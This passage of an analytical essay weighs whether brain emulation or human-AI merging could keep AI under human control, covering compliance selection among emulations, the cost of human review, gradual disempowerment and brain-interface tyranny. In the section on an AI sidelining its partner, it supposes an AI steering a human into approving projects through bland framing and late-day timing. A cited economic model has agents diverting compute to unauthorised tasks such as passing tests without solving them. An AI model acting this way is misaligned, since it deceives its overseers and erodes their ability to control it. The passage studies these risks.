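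Hanson's fellow economist Bryan Caplan asked on Econlib (2016) why firms wouldn't mostly copy the most "robot-like" humans. In another Econlib post a month later (2016), he argued that creators could select docile personalities and that, without moral or legal barriers, slavery would be an option. Hanson's answer, quoted in Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, is that slavery "offers little profit when wages are near subsistence". This may be right about ownership, but a free em could still have little control over its life. If it must earn its processing time every day, it can't easily refuse an order, because it may stop running if it loses the job.

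A small commercial advantage would be enough to change the population. Suppose one em in 1,000 is unusually compliant, and firms make 10 percent more copies of this type in each round of hiring. Compliant ems will be in the majority after n rounds, where

1.1ⁿ = 999, so n ≈ 73.

With weekly hiring, that would take less than a year and a half. With an advantage of only 1 percent, it would take a little over 13 years. By then, people with a habit of objecting would have almost disappeared from the workforce that was supposed to keep AI under human control, even if every em had exactly the values of the person it came from and nobody had edited any of them.

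Hanson doubts that selection would go very far. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman on Overcoming Bias, he argues that ordinary contracts could secure most of the gains from cooperation. Before being copied, an em could agree to the terms of the copy's life, including when it would end. Employers would then need workers who accepted such terms peacefully, and would gain little from selecting for total devotion. He also thinks that extreme loyalty would weaken some other trait, perhaps mental agility, and that endless copies of one mind would produce fewer new ideas.

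These are good reasons to doubt that every em would be a fanatic. They give less reason to expect dissent to survive, since only an unusually accommodating person would accept a contract that ends in their own deletion. But people who wanted emulations as overseers wouldn't have to recruit them from this market. A legislature could choose a few dozen people by election or lottery, include some known to be difficult, and guarantee their running costs whatever they decided. This would work only while the overseers' decisions didn't have to cover their costs, and AI that isn't copied from a person would probably be cheaper than any emulation.

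### Brain-like AI that copies nobody

Research on brain emulation might first produce brain-like AI that isn't a copy of any person. Salamon notes that emulation needs better hardware, better brain imaging and better models of neurons, all of which would also speed up the development of brain-like AI. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom worried that a push for emulation would lead to machines that borrowed some of the brain's methods without copying any person's values. He added that even if emulations came first, more powerful AI would probably follow, so humanity would have to survive two dangerous transitions.

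The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum makes the strongest version of this argument. It accepts that a true emulation would be "aligned or mostly-aligned" and well worth having. But it argues that researchers could emulate useful parts of a brain long before they could emulate a whole person, and that AI companies would take whatever worked. Solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problem would therefore do harm, and most projects that made progress would stop in that range. The essay names Flourish, a company with $500 million that hopes to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

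One answer is to copy the brain without studying how it works, which the 2008 roadmap suggests is possible. Eckersley and Sandberg think it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start, though they present this as a weak prediction. They are more confident that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. According to the forum essay, though, pure copying wouldn't work in practice. Researchers would have to test their methods on small pieces of brain, and anyone who can copy a whole cortex can also copy a useful part of one.

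The danger is real in principle, but by 2026 it matters less because AI that isn't copied from any person has advanced very fast with little help from brain research. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that an extra $100 million for emulation would bring forward advanced AI by only about a day. The same progress weakens the case for emulation as a safeguard, because emulation will probably arrive too late. The essay estimates that even superintelligent AI would need about a year to produce the first human emulation, since it would still have to grow cells, scan tissue and test the method on mice. Emulations could then be useful mainly if countries had agreed to halt AI development while they waited. The essay puts the chance that such a halt happens and emulations are useful at about 1 percent.

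### If the person does not survive

Scanning would kill the volunteer's body, and philosophers disagree about whether she would live on as the emulation. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. A little over a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. Chalmers is happier with a gradual process that replaces the brain piece by piece. Susan Schneider, in her 2019 book *Artificial You*, doubts that uploading preserves the person at all. She points out that if the scan left the original alive, the original and the copy would be two different people.

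This dispute matters less for humanity's control of AI than it seems to, because a faithful copy would make the decisions the volunteer would have made, for her reasons, whether or not it was her. The copy would be like an executor who carries out a person's wishes after her death, except that it could also judge questions that no will had foreseen. But if Schneider is right, someone who uploads to stay in charge of her own AI has made a terrible mistake, because she would be dead and her copy would be in charge instead.

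Disagreement about whether a person survives scanning could affect who becomes an emulation. People who think scanning is death will mostly refuse it, so the first overseers would come largely from those who believe they would survive or who don't much mind dying. Either attitude might also make them more willing to let a host delete them, which would be a problem because an overseer's job is to refuse.

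Copying would also make it unclear who holds an elected office, and no constitution has a rule for this. If an elected official became two emulations and they disagreed about whether to shut down an AI system, each could truthfully say it remembered winning the election. The law would have to specify in advance which one holds the office, or require them to agree. Otherwise the host could settle the dispute by choosing which one to run.

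## Would competition push the human out of a merged system?

A merger might begin with all four conditions for real control in place and lose them later. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, expects exactly that. He grants that adding AI to a person may bring advantages at first, but gives an argument for why they wouldn't last:

1. The ability of AI keeps growing.
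2. The ability of the human brain stays about the same.
3. The brain therefore becomes "nothing but a bottleneck in the combined system".
4. A part that slows the system down and adds nothing of value eventually loses its role, "either explicitly or at least implicitly".

Yampolskiy considers genetic enhancement and uploading as ways around the second premise, but thinks they would replace humanity with what is essentially another species. The fourth premise needs more support than he gives it, because people often keep things that slow them down. Banks keep vault doors for security, for example, even though they delay withdrawals. Whether a merged system would keep its human for similar reasons depends partly on how much the human slows it down.

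### The price of an hour's review

Suppose a task takes nine hours of work and one hour of human review, and AI cuts the work to one minute. The task now takes 61 minutes instead of 600, so it is about 10 times faster. Without the review, it would take one minute, which is 600 times faster than the original.

| Length of review | Whole task before AI | Whole task with AI | Speed-up over the original ten hours |
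|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 600 minutes | 61 minutes | 10 times |
| 30 minutes | 570 minutes | 31 minutes | 19 times |
| 10 minutes | 550 minutes | 11 minutes | 55 times |
| 1 minute | 541 minutes | 2 minutes | 300 times |
| None | 540 minutes | 1 minute | 600 times |

Before AI, halving the review saved only 5 percent of the time, so a manager had little reason to do it. With AI, the same cut nearly doubles the output. A faster AI that did its minute of work in a second would save less than 2 percent of the time, so anyone who wants to go much faster has to shorten the review.

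The human could lose her role "implicitly", without anyone proposing to abolish it. If she has an hour to review each decision, one firm might cut that to 30 minutes, its rivals might follow, and someone might then try 15. After four halvings she would have less than four minutes. She would still sign everything, and the firm could truthfully say that a human approves each decision, but she could no longer judge what she approves.

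A firm could instead hire more reviewers to work in parallel. It could then handle more tasks, but reviewers' pay would be nearly its whole cost, and so the obvious place to save money. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models what happens when the supply of human checking is fixed. In its example, software can do a fifth of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so the share checked is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If output doubles, people have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share falls to 0.4. The loss may be smaller than these figures suggest if people check the riskiest work first.

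Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the gap between what AI can do and what people can check to widen, because computing keeps making work cheaper while checking still takes human time. They call the present arrangement, with a human in the loop, "dynamically unstable". They also expect good reviewers to become scarcer, because AI takes over the routine tasks that teach junior staff to judge work, and experts who record what they know help to train the AI that replaces them. Using AI to check AI may give false confidence, since both systems can have the same blind spots.

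Catalini and colleagues argue that firms can find it "privately rational" to release work that nobody has verified. Suppose a review costs $100 and always catches a serious error that occurs once in 1,000 tasks. If the error would cost the firm $50,000, the review saves the firm only $50 on average, so the firm drops it. If the error would also cost other people $150,000, the review saves everyone combined $200 on average and is worth keeping. A law that made the firm pay for the whole loss would give it a reason to keep the review, and Catalini and colleagues recommend liability rules of this kind.

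Liability is a good way to deal with careless firms, but it protects people from errors more than it protects their control. If better AI cut the error rate to one in 10,000, the review would be worth only $20, and even a firm that paid for all the harm it caused would drop it. Customers might be happy with that, but the person who merged with the AI to stay in charge of it would still lose their job.

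### An AI with its own reason to sideline its partner

Competition could push the human aside even if the AI were indifferent. An AI with its own goals might also want to remove the human, as niplav pointed out about merging through an implant.

Competition would not have to push the human out of a merged system to weaken her control. For example, an AI whose goal is to complete as many projects as possible might have a human partner who vetoes one in 20. It could get her to approve all 20 by describing the doubtful project blandly, or by presenting it late in the day when she is tired. This would not require any hostility toward her, and her approval would make the project look safer to everyone else.

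This supports niplav's conclusion that merging with an AI that single-mindedly pursues a goal helps only if the AI is already aligned. Supporters can reply that the AI doesn't have to be perfectly aligned, since one that often misunderstood its partner but accepted correction could improve a great deal by working closely with her. They are right, and this is a good reason to build such systems, but it doesn't address Musk's original worry about an AI that turns on people.

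Markets might provide some restraint. In a model by Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents, which can divert some of it to tasks their owners never authorised, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem. The owner keeps formal authority but can't undo what the agent has already done. An agent with total capacity A chooses the diverted amount b that maximises

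m × profit(A − b) + f(b),

where m is the share of profit that people expect to keep after possible economy-wide losses, and f(b) is the agent's reward from the unauthorised task.

When AI agents divert much of their effort away from useful work, firms have less useful AI to combine with human work, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to do more of it. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy. This risk lowers the agents' return from useful work but not their return from diversion, so useful work becomes less attractive to them. Depending on which effect is stronger, the economy can settle at a low or high level of diversion.

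Pinter asked leading AI systems for plausible values. With their central estimates, the model produces a single outcome, with fairly little diversion. These estimates are weak evidence because they are AI systems' guesses about AI systems. The agents in the model also hold back only because they care about profit, and an agent that gave profit no weight would divert everything.

In an extended version of the model, owners can pay to check their agents. If they all check more, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. People could still gain if firms moved a little money from AI capacity to checking, but the firms would have to do it together.

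### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence through many separate decisions to use the more competitive machine, without any AI seizing power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people to function. Wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 percent of America's national income, and governments depend on taxpayers, officials, and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this need is easy to underrate because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI did most of the work, generated the tax revenue and guarded the buildings, a government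 would lose much less by ignoring its citizens.

They compare this with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway earns a lot from oil and remains a democracy. It had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil, which is a reason to act early. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the use of AI before governments lose their reason to look after citizens. Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in relying on redistribution, though, because people who live on state payments depend more on the state than it does on them.

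Checks and balances may not help much, because the same pressures act on every institution at once. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes it easier to replace more people. Companies that insist on strict human oversight may lose business to those that don't.

Merging could be an early stage of this process. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If these teams win because they are faster, but their human members wouldn't endorse the work on reflection, the economy would drift from human values while still employing people. Between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions became more common in the feedback that Claude users submitted, though a change in who sends feedback could explain the rise.

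Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, describes how institutions that regard human judgment as an "expensive bottleneck" could end up bypassing it, making people less able to exercise it each time. Citizens would keep their votes and formal authority, but these would no longer give them much influence over decisions.

### Would people lose everything, or notice in time?

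In the most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) accepts that human wages may disappear but points out that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax them. He thinks the convincing scenarios for gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He guesses that a world where AI is technically aligned and everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either.

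Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. He describes people as selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and says an aligned AI might serve them much better than they serve themselves. He thinks people could respond to problems as they appeared, with AI's help, because the process would be gradual.

His case is stronger on wealth than on control. He remarks that an owner could compete well by letting AI make money without oversight. That owner would benefit without being in control, much like the British king, who has no power to set the taxes that His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects in his name. The arrangement would also be fragile, because ownership depends on a state to enforce it, and people who lose their savings can't earn them back if nobody needs their work.

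Others object that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes matters worse but leaving out feedback that could slow or reverse the decline. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas he expects political movements, countermovements and serious conflict, perhaps well before the most capable AI arrives. The English monarchy's loss of power gives him some support, since it involved serious conflict, including the execution of Charles I. But Jedlička doesn't estimate how strong the resistance would be, and people who depend on AI for their work may find it hard to resist.

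*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, answers that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Sahoo also expects this formal authority to survive, so the dispute is over whether it would still have any effect. The forum essay *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* instead questions whether institutions serve people as well today as the theory requires. If they already serve people badly, people have less to lose, but voters are also less able to put things right.

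### What could keep the human in place

A law that requires every firm to keep human decision-makers removes the advantage of dropping them. Kulveit and colleagues support such laws but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule makes people give up, the more they gain by evading it. Countries with strict rules could also fall behind those without them.

How much speed is sacrificed depends on how much review the law requires. In the earlier example, fully reviewing every task would give up about 98 percent of the possible speed. If only one task in 100 got the full hour of review, the average time would be 1 + 0.01 × 60 = 1.6 minutes per task, still 375 times faster than before AI. Reviewing one in 20 would leave the work 150 times faster. Rules that require only partial review are much easier to defend against pressure from impatient managers and foreign competitors.

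The AI can't be allowed to choose those few tasks, because it could leave out the ones its human partner would reject. A fixed rule could require human review of anything irreversible or above a certain sum, plus a random sample of the rest. Firms might still split a large payment into small ones to avoid the limit, as people do with bank reporting rules, so an outside auditor would have to check for that.

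Military competition would put the most pressure on human control, because a slow decision can lose a battle. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each country might insist that its adversaries keep human control of their weapons. A country could distrust enemy officers and still prefer them to machines without compassion. This gives rivals a shared interest in a treaty, but inspectors would struggle to enforce it. A country could show them a weapon that waits for an officer's approval, then change the software after they left.

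Customers may also pay for human judgment. Catalini and colleagues expect some human work to keep its value because people care about status and human connection. This demand protects human control only if people can tell whether they are getting human judgment. Parents in a custody dispute, for example, might insist on a human judge even if an AI made fewer mistakes, but they would be poorly served by a judge who had four minutes to read the AI's recommendation before announcing it.

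The best reply to Yampolskiy is that some decisions, like whether to move nearer to one's parents, depend on what the people involved want. When residents choose between a new bridge and a park, the decision is meant to serve them, so a town that left them out to save time would build the wrong thing.

This reply has a limit, because an AI can also predict what people want, and acting on a prediction is quicker than asking. Yampolskiy illustrates how control could shift to the AI in steps with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under what he calls explicit control, the car stops in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it finds a safe place first, and under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for a request and takes the passenger to the gym. Most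 people would prefer the rest stop to the highway, and a car company could sell each step as an improvement, but the passenger keeps control only if the car still obeys an order to stop where it is.

### If only some people merge

A merger that worked well for its users could still be bad for everyone else. If 1 percent of people merged and each became ten times as productive, they would produce about 9 percent of all output (10/109). If they became 100 times as productive, they would produce slightly more than everyone else combined. Others would then have to merge to keep up, or live on what the merged people chose to share.

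The firms that ran the systems might gain more than the people who used them. In a legislature split 52 to 48, a company whose AI advised ten of the 52 would need to sway only three of them to reverse the result. Musk has said he wants merging to prevent a monopoly on digital intelligence, but a merger that depended on one company's servers could create one. In his objection to gradual disempowerment, Davidson similarly thinks power is more likely to end up with a few owners, executives and officials than with nobody.

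Governments could go further by using the devices directly. *A new x-risk factor* (Rafferty, 2020), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that brain-computer interfaces could make totalitarian rule permanent. A state could detect dissent in people's brains before they acted on it, and stimulate their brains to punish or prevent such thoughts. Dictatorships now fall to uprisings, coups and invasions, but one with a loyal population and nuclear weapons might never fall. Democracies would still collapse from time to time, so the number of dictatorships would tend to grow.

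Rafferty put the risk for the next hundred years at about 1 percent, by multiplying five guesses:

- 70 percent that someone develops suitable devices and they become widespread
- 30 percent that some government uses them to control its population
- 5 percent that such rule spreads across the world
- 90 percent that it then reaches practically everyone
- 90 percent that it lasts indefinitely

The product is 0.85 percent, and a less cautious set of guesses gave 5.4 percent. Rafferty claimed only moderate confidence that the first set was right to within a factor of ten. If the third guess, the chance of worldwide spread, were 1 percent instead of 5, the product would fall below 0.2 percent.

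Forum readers doubted that the technology would arrive in time to matter. Each brain represents complex thoughts in its own way, so reading them reliably may be harder than building very capable AI, which would then arrive first and change the situation. Devices that require surgery might also remain too expensive or too tightly regulated for a government to implant in most citizens. But one reader thought Rafferty had underestimated the chance of worldwide spread, because a dictatorship could outgrow its rivals without conquering them.

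Readers also pointed out that free societies could use the same devices to protect themselves. An interface could check that soldiers meant their oath to defend the constitution, and leaders could prove to rival governments that they had no secret weapons programme. Such checks would be valuable if they worked, but the people with the most power would have to submit to them first, because a government that scanned its citizens and exempted its ministers would have built most of what Rafferty feared.
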